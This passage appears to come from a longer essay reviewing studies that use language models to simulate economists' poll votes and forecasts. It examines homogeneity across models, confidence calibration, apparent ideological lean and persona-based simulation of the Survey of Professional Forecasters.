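A cleaner test would put the Clark Center's statements to one model before and after its preference training and compare the spread of the votes. None of these studies does that, and outside researchers can't do it with the leading commercial models because the developers don't release the earlier versions. Using a base model instead may not solve the problem, since the base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested on Americans' economic opinions often got the vote shares wrong and gave many unusable replies.

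### Raising the temperature

If the replies are too uniform, a researcher can raise the temperature until they spread out. This can work well on a single question. In the poll comparing AI with the internet, the real votes were 66 percent "uncertain", 21 percent "agree" and 13 percent "disagree". Suppose a model gives those answers probabilities of 97, 2 and 1 percent. A temperature of 3 changes them to 67, 18 and 15 percent, each within 3 percentage points of the real vote.

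The temperature of 3 that worked for the first question produces too much dissent on the European poll on banning ChatGPT, where most panelists agreed with the statement. If a model assigns 97 percent probability to agreement, with the same 2 and 1 percent left over, it will again produce 15 percent dissent. That is about six dissenters among 39 voters, while the real panel had one. To choose a suitable temperature for each question, the researcher would already have to know how divided the economists were, which is what the simulation was meant to estimate.

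The extra dissenters would also lack reasons of their own, unlike Karl Whelan, the one real dissenter on the ChatGPT ban, who had an argument for his vote. When the model votes before explaining, the explanation cannot affect the vote. A random draw produces "disagree", and the model then writes whatever usually follows that word.

Asking for the reasoning before the vote works somewhat better, because different words sampled early in a reply can lead to different arguments and so to different votes. But the arguments are still only those that one model is likely to produce. At a high temperature, longer replies also start to become incoherent, because the setting makes unlikely words more probable everywhere, even where only one word makes sense.

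### Repeating a whole research project

A model's answers can vary far more when the task is long. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had GPT-5.2 repeat a research project that 164 human teams had already carried out. The teams all received the same 720 million trades in EURO STOXX 50 index futures and the same six hypotheses, for example that the share of trading volume from clients had not changed over time. Their estimates differed because they made different decisions, such as which statistical model to use, whether to calculate a measure daily, and what to do about outliers.

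The model received the instructions the human teams had seen and a description of the confidential data. It wrote code, which ran on a local computer, and revised it after any error. A separate call to GPT-5.2 then identified the decisions in the finished code. The resulting estimates were much less dispersed than the human ones, and for most of the hypotheses a statistical test rejected the idea that the two sets came from the same distribution.

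The decisions explain much of this. To estimate a trend, the model mostly fitted a straight line to the levels of the data. The human teams were more evenly divided among that method, the average percentage change and the average difference in logarithms. The model almost never worked with daily data, which human teams often used, and it rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing minutes of trading. Three other OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) made similar choices. The differences largely remained when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small group of the best human submissions, so careless human work does not explain them.

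Although this task was data analysis rather than an opinion poll, the result bears on whether randomness will produce real variety when a task involves enough reasoning. The model had dozens of opportunities to take a different defensible approach, but it kept using the same few approaches.

Serafin Grundl's comparison, presented in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), found more variety. Separate runs of the same model produced substantially different estimates. The AI medians were similar to the human median, but the human estimates had wider tails. Some of those extreme estimates may well be mistakes, and the blog suggests, perhaps jokingly, that the AI systems hallucinated less than the people did. A narrower spread can therefore be an improvement in empirical work. This is harder to argue for an opinion poll, which is meant to record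 what the panelists think, whether or not their views are sensible.

### Fifteen models and 885 statements

Gürdal and Torul made the largest comparison with real votes, asking many models once each. They collected 534 polls from the Clark Center's US, European and finance panels, published between November 2011 and January 2026. Removing questions that were not about economics or that relied on links and images left 885 statements, 759 of them from the US panel, and 45,983 responses from 179 economists.

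They chose three models from each of five developers, one older and two recent:

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| xAI | Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 Chat, Reasoner |

Every model received the same prompt, which began "You are an expert academic economist" and introduced the statement as an IGM poll question. Each model was asked to choose one of the five answers, give a reason in one or two sentences, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The temperature was 0. Only the DeepSeek models R1 and Reasoner worked through the question at length before answering, because they do so by default.

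This design is tidy because any difference between two models' votes must come from the models. But naming the poll may lead a model to recall the published result instead of forming a judgment, and using a single prompt makes it impossible to tell how much the votes depend on its wording.

The votes, pooled over all the statements, were as follows. The middle column leaves out the economists who gave none of the five answers.

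| Answer | Economists, as published | Economists, votes only | 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | – | – |

The 45,983 responses include the abstentions at the bottom of the table, so the number of actual votes is about 37,700. The abstentions may also combine panelists who said they had no opinion with panelists who didn't answer. In the European poll on banning ChatGPT, the Clark Center lists Rachel Griffith of Manchester under "No Opinion" and Beata Javorcik of Oxford under "Did Not Answer". "No Opinion" is a response to the question, while "Did Not Answer" might mean only that the panelist was busy that week.

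Gürdal and Torul compare the models' 59.9 percent for "agree" with the published 33.3 percent and call it nearly double. Compared with the economists' share of the votes alone, the models' figure is about one and a half times as high. Even this ratio exaggerates the difference in opinion, because the models almost never chose "strongly agree". When the two answers are combined, the models agreed 60.0 percent of the time and the economists 56.5 percent. The models differed from the economists mainly in failing to distinguish between agreeing and agreeing strongly.

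The models chose one of the two disagreeing answers 27.5 percent of the time, against 17.9 percent for economists. Much of this disagreement came from a few models. Grok 4.1 disagreed to some degree with half of the statements and answered "uncertain" to fewer than 1 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed about as often as the economists and was uncertain about a third of the time. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 Chat also answered "uncertain" more often on statements that divided the economists. Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku almost never answered "uncertain", however divided the economists were.

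The pooled dispersion ratio, which follows from the table, is about 0.90. That looks respectable, but pooled votes can hide near-unanimity on each statement.

Only 0.1 percent of the votes were "strongly agree". All of them seem to have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose that answer 1.4 percent of the time, or for about a dozen statements. Gürdal and Torul attribute the pattern to preference training, and point out that the models' written reasons often express more conviction than their votes. This is plausible, but they tested no base model, and the temperature setting could also explain the pattern. At a temperature of 0, a model gives only its most likely answer, so one that assigned 60 percent probability to "agree" and 40 percent to "strongly agree" on every statement would never vote "strongly agree". The 0.1 percent therefore shows only how rarely "strongly agree" was the most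 likely answer, and it could have been a close second hundreds of times.

The models matched economists less closely in some fields than in others. In health, education and welfare, the models agreed with 72.4 percent of the statements, while the published figure for economists was 40.4 percent. The human figure again appears to include abstentions. If economists abstained in this field as often as they did overall, excluding abstentions would raise their figure to about 49 percent and reduce the gap from 32 points to 23. That is still a large gap for a subject on which economists hold very mixed views.

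### Matching the modal answer

On average, the 15 models gave the economists' modal answer 57.8 percent of the time. Gemini 3.0 Flash gave it most often (64.6 percent), followed by GPT-5.2 (63.6 percent), and Grok 4.1 gave it least often (45.2 percent). The newest model in a family was not always the best, since Grok 4 scored higher than Grok 4.1, at 59.0 percent.

Gürdal and Torul also found that individual human panelists gave the modal answer only 52.4 percent of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models gave it more often. If each model is supposed to stand in for one economist, this is a fault, because a panel that represented the profession accurately would average about 52 percent. A higher average means that fewer simulated panelists hold a minority view or decline to take a side.

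A single answer at temperature 0 can also be treated as the model's best guess at the most common view among economists. The ideal match rate is then 100 percent, and the best model in the study falls well short at 64.6 percent. The same rate is too high if the model is meant to simulate an individual economist, so anyone quoting a match rate has to say which use was intended.

The match rates also depend on the type of question. Every model did worse on the 134 statements about what governments or others should do than on the 751 about facts and effects, by margins from 2.7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3. Gürdal and Torul sorted the statements by keyword and take the gap as a sign that questions of value are harder for models. But economists may be more divided over such statements, which would also make the modal answer harder to match. Separating the two explanations would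 require the economists' own match rate on each type of statement, which Gürdal and Torul do not give.

### Fifteen models as a panel

Pairwise agreement is the study's most informative result because it compares votes on the same statement. The 15 models form 105 pairs. On average, a pair of models gave the same answer to 69.4 percent of the statements, and a pair of economists to 39.1 percent.

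These figures are easier to picture as votes. If 12 of 15 panelists give one answer and three give another, 66 percent of the pairs agree, and if they split 13 to two, 75 percent do. The models' average corresponds to about 12 or 13 of the 15 giving the same answer. A split of nine, four and two, in which 41 percent of pairs agree, comes close to the economists' level of agreement.

Some of the gap is an artifact of the answer scale. An economist who agrees and another who strongly agrees count as a mismatch, and the models avoided nearly all mismatches of this type by never using the stronger answer. Correlations between two panelists' votes give less weight to these small differences. They averaged 0.65 for the models and 0.37 for the economists, so the models' votes are still much more alike by this measure.

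The comparison also covers a narrower group than the study's 179 economists, because Gürdal and Torul included only pairs who had faced at least 100 of the same questions. The European panel supplied 98 questions and the finance panel 29, so by those counts nearly all of the 3,419 qualifying pairs must consist of long-serving members of the US panel. Economists drawn from the whole profession might well agree with each other less, which would widen the gap.

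One might expect the models to agree simply because many statements have an obvious answer. Gürdal and Torul tested this by sorting the statements into thirds according to how much the economists' votes varied:

| Statements | Two models agree | Two economists agree | Gap | Models' disagreement as a share of economists' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most settled third | 79.6% | 46.5% | 33.1 points | 38% |
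| Most contested third | 61.0% | 31.2% | 29.8 points | 57% |

They emphasize that the gap widens in relative terms, because the ratio of model agreement to human agreement rises from 1.7 on settled statements to 2.0 on contested ones. The last two columns, calculated from the same figures, suggest the opposite. The gap in percentage points is slightly smaller on contested statements, and the models reproduce more of the human disagreement there. The models do respond to controversy, since two of them disagree on 39 percent of contested statements, compared with 20 percent of settled ones. But they start from such high agreement that their disagreement on contested statements stays well below the economists' 69 percent. By either measure, obvious answers can't explain a gap of 30 points on the statements that divided the profession most.

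The models do not always converge on the economists' view, either. On average, a model matched the economists' modal answer 57.8 percent of the time, but two models matched each other 69.4 percent of the time. Two models can't both give the economists' modal answer more often than either one does, so on average a pair must have agreed on a different answer for at least 11.6 percent of the statements. A vote among the 15 models would not remove these shared errors and might make them look like a consensus.

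Choosing models from different developers adds little variety to a panel's answers. Two models from the same developer agreed 70.8 percent of the time, and two from different developers 69.2 percent. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of mixing developers, because each family includes an older model that may differ a good deal from its successors. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, are not near-copies. Still, a researcher who adds Gemini and Grok to a panel of GPT models to represent different schools of thought should expect very little gain.

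Chupilkin found a similar pattern in an earlier generation of models, which gave different ratings but had similar priorities. He put his fiscal stimulus scenarios to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their average support for the package ranged from 48.6 out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 64.3 for Claude Haiku 3.5. High unemployment lowered Sonnet's rating by 42 points and Haiku's by only 12. Yet unemployment was the most important consideration for all five models, and growth and inflation were generally among the least important. No model put growth first, as some economists would. The models differed in how strongly they supported the package, but they lacked the differences in values that explain much of the disagreement over policy among economists.

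Models can be just as much alike when they judge research. In the second part of Grundl's paper, which Marginal Revolution quotes, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each reviewed the same 300 groups of submissions, with one human and three AI entries in each group. On average, all three ranked GPT-5.4 first, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex, Opus 4.6 and the human researchers. Opus thus ranked its own work below that of both GPT models. Averages over 300 groups can conceal many disagreements about individual submissions, but three human referees with different tastes would be unlikely to produce such a uniform result.

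All of this concerns differences between models, because a single answer at temperature 0 doesn't show how much one model's answers vary. Suppose each of the 15 models gave "agree" a 55 percent probability and "disagree" 45 percent on some statement. At temperature 0 they would be unanimous, but at temperature 1 any two of them would agree only about half the time. Gürdal and Torul's data would look the same if all 15 models were certain. The comparison with economists is still fair in one respect, since a panelist also votes once for the answer that seems best and leaves any doubts for the comment box. A fuller test would sample every model many times on every statement and measure how much of the variation is within models and how much is between them. The variation within each model would still come from repeated draws from one source, with all the limits of Chupilkin's 100 repetitions.

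## Stated confidence and the missing dissenters

A single vote at temperature 0 doesn't show how close a model came to voting differently. Gürdal and Torul also asked each of their 15 models to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, as Clark Center panelists do. If the ratings were lower for statements that divide economists, they would at least indicate disagreement that the models' uniform votes don't show.

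The models' confidence ratings averaged 7.47, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Every model was more confident than the average economist, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 6.49 to Gemini 3.0 Flash at 8.48. The economists also used far more of the scale. The entropy of their ratings, a measure of variety, was about what it would be if they had used nine of the ten numbers equally often, compared with five numbers for Sonnet 4.6 and two for Claude 3 Haiku.

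### What the ratings predict

In the first of two regressions for each model, Gürdal and Torul tested whether the model is more likely to match the economists' modal answer when its confidence is higher. For Grok 4, each extra point of confidence was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a match. They detected no relationship for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude 3 Haiku. On the most contested third of the statements, the rise was 16.5 percentage points for Grok 4 and 7 for Sonnet 4.6, but almost zero for Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

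Even the steep slopes are of limited use, because most models' ratings vary little. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest difference between its average confidence when it matched and when it didn't, at 0.57 points. The ratings also contain little information as measured by the Brier score, which treats a confidence of 7 as a 70 percent forecast of a match and averages the squared errors, so lower is better. A model that answered 5 every time would score 0.25, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. GPT-5.2 had the best score, 0.238, but it would have scored 0.231 by stating its overall match rate, 63.6 percent, on every statement.

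The second regression estimates how a model's confidence changes as economists disagree more, as measured by the standard deviation of their votes. If the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1.1, Sonnet 4.6's confidence would fall by about 1.5 points and Grok 4.1's by only 0.4. Grok 4.1's confidence ratings averaged 8.4, although it matched the economists least often of all the models. Anyone relying on those ratings would get almost no warning that a statement was controversial.

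The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of controversy. In the poll comparing AI with the internet, two-thirds of the votes were "uncertain", so the standard deviation was only 0.58. A model could be confident about that statement and still pass this test. Even when Sonnet 4.6's confidence falls, the drop doesn't show how many economists disagree or what they think instead.

The models' stated confidence also has little connection with their written explanations. Gürdal and Torul measured how ambiguous each explanation was using semantic similarity rating (SSR), a method that turns an explanation into probabilities over the five answers. For 12 of the 15 models, ambiguity had no significant correlation with confidence. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more confident when its explanations were more ambiguous. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the confidence ratings come from a process largely separate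 from the one behind the explanations. That may be right, but each explanation was only one or two sentences long, and a noisy measure of ambiguity would also produce correlations near zero.

### Why the economists look badly calibrated

The usual summary of such ratings is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence *c* with the share *a* of its answers that were correct. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers *n* in each bin:

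ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) |*a* − *c*|

Here "correct" means matching the economists' modal answer. If a model gave 600 answers with a confidence of 8 and 60 percent were correct, and 285 answers with a confidence of 6 and 55 percent were correct, its error would be (600 × 0.20 + 285 × 0.05)/885, or about 0.15.

By this measure, 13 of the 15 models are better calibrated than the economists:

| | Mean confidence | Matches modal answer | Difference | Calibration error |
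|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 3.8 points | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 6.0 points | 0.101 |
| Grok 4 | 77.4% | 59.0% | 18.4 points | 0.187 |
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 5.4 points | 0.218 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 56.8% | 23.0 points | 0.232 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 38.9 points | 0.391 |

This is surprising, since Gürdal and Torul elsewhere describe several models as severely overconfident. Their explanation is that the models are well calibrated on settled statements, which dominate the average, and badly calibrated on contested ones.

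The table suggests another explanation. Calibration error is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and the overall match rate. For the models, this difference accounts for nearly all of the error, leaving at most 0.041. The economists' mean confidence is close to their match rate, but 0.164 of their error remains after subtracting this difference. The remainder comes from how confidence varies among them. Moderately confident economists match the modal answer most often, and the match rate drops among the most confident.

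This result doesn't reflect badly on the panelists, because they weren't trying to predict the majority. A panelist rates confidence in her own view, so a confidence of 9 in a minority view counts as a large error even if the view is right. The scale also doesn't define a 7 as a 70 percent chance of anything. The models' prompt likewise asked only for "confidence", and a model that usually gives the common answer and is never very sure will score well. The models' low calibration errors therefore don't prove that they can judge their own knowledge.

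The Clark Center's poll *Institutions and Prosperity* shows how the penalty arises. It asked whether democracies deliver substantially better economic growth than other forms of government, on average and over the long term. Of the 42 panelists who voted, 30 agreed, six strongly agreed, six were uncertain and none disagreed.

| Confidence | Votes | Matching the modal answer, "agree" |
|---|---|---|
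| 1 to 3 | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| 4 to 7 | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 4 (44%) |

Christopher Udry of Northwestern agreed with a confidence of 3, commenting that the statement was probably true but "not something we can know with great confidence". In the calculation, he counts as badly underconfident because he matched the majority. Nancy Stokey of Chicago answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 because she saw "plenty of examples on both sides", so she counts as wrong and overconfident. The other four confident panelists who missed the modal answer sided with the majority but chose "strongly agree".

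### The confident economists whom models miss

Gürdal and Torul found a related pattern when they compared each model's vote with individual economists' votes on the same statement. All 15 models were less likely to match economists who reported higher confidence. On average, the chance of a match fell by 1.85 percentage points per unit of confidence, which appears to mean one point on the ten-point scale. If so, the average model would be about 11 percentage points less likely to match an economist with a confidence of 10 than one with a confidence of 4. The effect was largest for Sonnet 4.6 (3.07 points) and smallest for Grok 4.1 (0.87).

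Under the proposed "contrarian confidence effect", the most confident economists tend to hold minority positions, and models that approximate the majority view leave those positions out. If so, a simulated panel would lack the dissenters with the strongest convictions, who may also have the most interesting arguments.

But the answer scale could produce the same result without any dissenters. The Clark Center poll also asked whether institutions such as laws and property rights substantially shape economic outcomes. Thirty-one panelists strongly agreed, with an average confidence of 8.1, and the other 12 who voted agreed, with an average of 6.4. A model that answered "agree" would match only the less confident group, even though both groups were on its side. The 15 models almost never chose "strongly agree", so they would rarely have matched the more confident group.

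A rough calculation suggests this is enough to explain the whole effect. About a fifth of the economists' votes are at the two ends of the scale. Suppose those voters report two more points of confidence than the rest, and a model matches none of their votes but half of the others. If confidence has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the match rate will fall by 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.5/2.5² = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points, for each extra point of confidence. That exceeds the 1.85-point fall in the data.

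Merging "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", then running the regression again would separate the two explanations. If the coefficient stayed negative, confident economists would be underrepresented. Gürdal and Torul don't report this version. Without it, their result shows that models miss economists with strong opinions, but those economists may often hold the majority view more strongly.

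### Laureates, schools and continents

The same method can show whether models favor particular groups of economists. Gürdal and Torul looked at Nobel laureates and at two traditional camps. "Freshwater" economists, here those at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, have a reputation for trusting markets. "Saltwater" economists, here those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, have a reputation for seeing more room for government. The figures below show how many percentage points more likely a model is to match a panelist in each group than a panelist in none of them.

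| Model | Nobel laureates | Freshwater | Saltwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 3.78 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.90 | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.95 | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.07 | 2.24 | 1.04 |

The laureate premium was statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models, though not for Sonnet 4.6. It ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 points. Gürdal and Torul suggest, as an explanation, that training data contain more writing by famous economists. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of each economist's writing the training data contained.

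They also report a "freshwater bias" in 13 models. That count compares freshwater economists with the unaffiliated group, but saltwater economists usually had a premium over that group too. The freshwater premium was larger than the saltwater premium in only 10 of the 15 models. If either premium were equally likely to be larger, the freshwater premium would be larger in 10 or more models about 15 percent of the time, even if the models were independent, which they aren't. Among the five models in the table, only Sonnet 4.6 shows a difference between the two premiums that is clearly larger than chance would explain, judging by the published standard errors.

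Abstentions may explain some of these premiums, since laureates and Chicago professors might answer more of the questions. The regressions use all 45,983 responses, including abstentions, and a model can't match an abstention. If a model matches about half of the votes economists cast, a group that abstains 4 percentage points less often will appear to have a premium of about 2 percentage points.

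Even if the premiums are real, they are small. Sonnet 4.6's premium for freshwater economists over unaffiliated ones is fewer than four extra matches per 100 votes. By comparison, the gap between how often two models agree and how often two economists do is about 30 points. It is also unclear what a match with a freshwater economist means. Richard Thaler, who studies how people fail to behave like rational market participants, is at Chicago, and Gordon and Dahl found no detectable tendency for panelists from the same employer to vote together.

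The models' closer agreement with American economists is harder to interpret. All 15 models matched US panelists more often than European ones, by 3.2 points for Sonnet 4.6, 3.0 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 2.2 for GPT-5.2, though the gap was not significant for Grok 4.1. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to training text that is mostly in English and about the US. But the two panels shared only one question, so the comparison can't hold the questions constant as the other regressions do. If the European questions were more divisive, or the European panelists more often uncertain, the models would match the Europeans less often even without a bias toward American views.

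For each of the 15 models, Gürdal and Torul identified the economist whose votes correlated most closely with the model's own. Raj Chetty of Harvard came first for eight of them, including all three of OpenAI's models and at least one from each of the other four developers. An economist needed only 50 questions in common with a model to be compared, so chance may have affected which one matched best, but a panel in which eight of 15 models vote most like the same economist plainly lacks variety.

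### Three economists written by a model

A second test in the same study suggests the opposite. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write justifications for all 885 statements in the style of Daron Acemoglu (MIT), John Cochrane (Hoover Institution) and Emmanuel Saez (Berkeley). They turned each justification into a vote by finding the most similar of five reference statements, one for each answer. Then they compared these votes with the positions they had extracted with SSR from the 15 models' own explanations.

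On 346 statements, the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two steps apart on the five-point scale. Fourteen of the 15 models were closer to Acemoglu on these statements, and Grok 4.1 was marginally closer to Cochrane. The two models that leaned furthest toward Acemoglu, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 Chat, were closer to him on about 55 percent of the statements and to Cochrane on about 30 percent. Over all 885 statements, the models were only slightly closer to Acemoglu, with an average position 1.10 steps from his, 1.12 from Saez's and 1.16 from Cochrane's.

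Gürdal and Torul infer that models reason like saltwater economists but vote like freshwater ones. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three personas that a model invented. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the economists' justifications and the reference statements, and was also one of the 15 models tested. The 346 statements are the ones on which Sonnet 4.6 expected Acemoglu and Cochrane to disagree, but the two economists may actually disagree on different ones.

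All three economists have real votes on record, so a partial check is possible. In the Clark Center poll on institutions, Acemoglu, who votes regularly on the US panel, agreed with a confidence of 7 that they substantially shape economic outcomes, while 31 colleagues strongly agreed. He explained that institutions leave "quite a bit of freedom to make different choices" within them. A model imitating him would very probably have chosen the stronger answer, because he is famous for arguing that institutions matter.

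Saez has also served on the US panel. In one Clark Center poll, he strongly agreed with a statement and rated his confidence at 9. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, described him and Kenneth Judd as the best-known economists on opposite sides of the debate over taxing capital income.

Cochrane's Clark Center record is long but covers only financial questions, so his votes can't confirm what the simulated Cochrane wrote about trade, health or the minimum wage. Only 29 questions in the study's sample come from the finance panel. A stereotype could also misrepresent his views. He wrote that deliberately reducing the Federal Reserve's balance sheet "throws sand in the wheels" if constraints start to bind, whereas a model imitating a free-market economist might well welcome a smaller balance sheet.

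### Do the models lean left?

Chupilkin reached a conclusion closer to the one from the simulated economists. His experiment was a conjoint, a design that varies several features of a choice at once to find how much weight each one gets. GPT-4o mini's ratings, out of 100, changed as follows when a forecast switched from low to high:

| Forecast | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 |
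| Environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Inequality | −14.3 |
| Risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Public debt | −9.0 |
| Inflation | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | +2.9 |

The weights varied sensibly with the policy. High inflation counted 12.9 points against a monetary policy decision, but only 5 or 6 against other policies. Chupilkin says some might call the overall pattern "left of center".

The wording may partly explain the small weight on growth. Both growth forecasts were good news, with growth rising by either 2 percentage points or 0.5, while the other forecasts contrasted a good outcome with a bad one, such as inflation near 2 percent or at 5 percent. The experimenter also chose the size of each contrast, and the environmental forecast had no numbers at all. More importantly, no economists rated the same scenarios. They might also put unemployment first, in which case the model's priorities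 would not be a bias relative to the profession.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared models with published research instead. It started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals, each recording whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or had no clear effect. Without seeing the results, four language models predicted what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. On the minimum wage, for instance, the interventionist might expect employment to hold up, while the free-marketeer might expect it to fall. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched one of them in 878 of these cases, the interventionist's in 507 and the free-marketeer's in 371.

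Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the results. On average, the models correctly predicted 70.3 percent of the findings that favored intervention and 59.8 percent of those that favored markets. Seventeen of the 20 did better on the findings that favored intervention. The gap was about 20 points in healthcare but only 1 point in trade. The overall gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5 when they compared findings of similar difficulty.

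In two Qwen models, training to follow instructions widened the gap, from 11.5 to 16.4 points in one and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the other. This fits the suspicion that later training can strengthen an existing lean, but two models from one developer are weak evidence.

Much of the gap could arise without any prejudice against markets. Lee and colleagues report that 57.7 percent of the published results favored intervention, as did 59.5 percent of the model predictions that matched one side or the other. Someone who knew nothing about the individual studies and guessed "intervention" 59.5 percent of the time would be right about 59.5 percent of the findings that favored intervention and 40.5 percent of the others, a gap of 19 points. The models may therefore be guessing the more common result when they are unsure. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the published literature may be a skewed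 sample of true effects.

The studies measure different things, so their findings are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. A model can give unemployment more weight than growth, slightly overestimate how often interventions work, and still match Chicago professors a little more often than Harvard ones. The models also differ in age. Chupilkin tested older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, while Lee and colleagues found that the newest releases had moved towards the market side.

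Where the two 2026 studies tested the same models, or nearly the same, their results even line up:

| Model | Freshwater premium minus saltwater premium | Extra accuracy on findings that favor intervention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 points | 10.2 points |
| Grok 4.1 (a "Fast" version in Lee and colleagues) | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9 points | −0.9 points |

Across the three models, the intervention advantage shrinks as the freshwater tilt grows, from its largest in the model with no tilt to none in the model with the strongest tilt. Three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it is some evidence against treating "left-leaning" as a fixed property of all language models.

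Neither Chupilkin nor Lee and colleagues put their questions to a panel of economists, so their results can't show whether correcting a model's lean would move a simulated panel closer to the profession's views or further from them.

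## Giving each simulated economist a biography

Gürdal and Torul gave all 15 of their models the same persona, an "expert academic economist". A researcher who wants more variety can give the model a different persona for each panelist, with its own degrees, employer and career. Most tests of this method use forecasting surveys.

The researcher collects or writes the biographies, then adds to each one the economic data available on the date of the survey, so that a forecaster in 2008 works from what people knew in 2008. The model answers the survey's questions as each person, and the researcher pools the answers and compares their median and spread with the human panel's. Usually only the biography changes from one persona's prompt to the next, so two simulated forecasters can differ only because of their biographies or randomness in the model's replies. *CFOs Meet LLMs* applies a similar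 method to finance chiefs.

### Reconstructing the American forecasters

*Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024) based its personas on real members of the US SPF. The Philadelphia Fed thanks most participants by name on its website, with names going back to 1999. Hansen and colleagues searched public sources for each person's employer, job title, degree, university and graduation year. They also recorded where the employer was based and whether the forecaster gave interviews or used Twitter. They inferred country of origin from clues such as where the person went to high school.

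In the prompt, Hansen and colleagues told the model that it was this named person, filling in the survey form for a particular quarter. They gave it the latest economic data available at the time and the SPF's median forecasts from the previous quarter, and told it to ignore anything that happened later. For each survey quarter from 1999 to 2023, GPT-4o mini, run at a temperature of 1, forecast more than 20 variables for that quarter and the next four. They report similar results with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.

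The published forecasts identify forecasters only by ID number, so outside researchers can't check whether a simulated forecaster resembles the real person its biography describes. They can only compare the simulated panel as a whole with the real one.

The simulated panel's median was usually a little more accurate than the human one. Four quarters ahead, its average error was 0.91 percentage points for unemployment (0.94 for the human median) and 1.15 for the three-month Treasury bill rate (1.21 for the human median). For unemployment and real GDP, it was more accurate than the human median in 63 to 81 percent of surveys, depending on the horizon. It was less accurate for consumer price inflation one quarter ahead (2.36 against 2.14), and its error for real consumer spending was more than ten times as large as the human median's. The model's training data run to October 2023, so some of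 its forecasts may reproduce outcomes from those data.

A simulated panel can forecast more accurately than human economists and still misrepresent what they expected. In the years after the 2008 crisis, when the Federal Reserve held short-term interest rates near zero, the median human forecast was repeatedly for rates to start rising within a year. The simulated median correctly stayed near zero until the increases that began in 2015, so anyone using it to learn what professional forecasters expected would have been misled for years.

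Hansen and colleagues also removed information from the prompt in stages. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the error with the full prompt.

| Left out of the prompt | Current quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Biographies and current data | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Biographies, current data and past SPF medians | 8.88 | 2.52 |

A few categories, mainly government spending and housing investment, inflate the 8.88, but the ranking is clear enough. Removing the biographies did little harm to accuracy. Only five of the 44 changes (22 variables at two horizons) were significant at the 5 percent level, and errors for current-quarter consumer price inflation fell by 10 percent. Last quarter's medians seem to have been by far the most valuable input, although Hansen and colleagues never removed those alone. Their importance helps explain the simulation's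 accuracy, but it is a bad sign for the spread of the forecasts, because every persona received the same medians.

### Was the simulated panel as divided as the real one?

Versions of this paper differ in what they claim about spread. An abstract that Hansen and colleagues posted in January 2025 says that the simulated forecasts "align closely with the accuracy and distribution of human predictions". Another, on Horton's research page, says that the panel replicates the "cross-sectional dispersion" of the human survey. The full draft of February 2025 is more cautious, calling the two sets of forecasts similar but reporting statistically significant differences between their distributions. Hansen and colleagues described the results in much the same way in slides from November 2025.

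Taken at face value, the draft's figures suggest that the simulated forecasters disagreed too much. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the standard deviation across forecasters was larger in the simulated panel for 16 of the 22 variables. For consumer price inflation, it was 0.57 percentage points larger.

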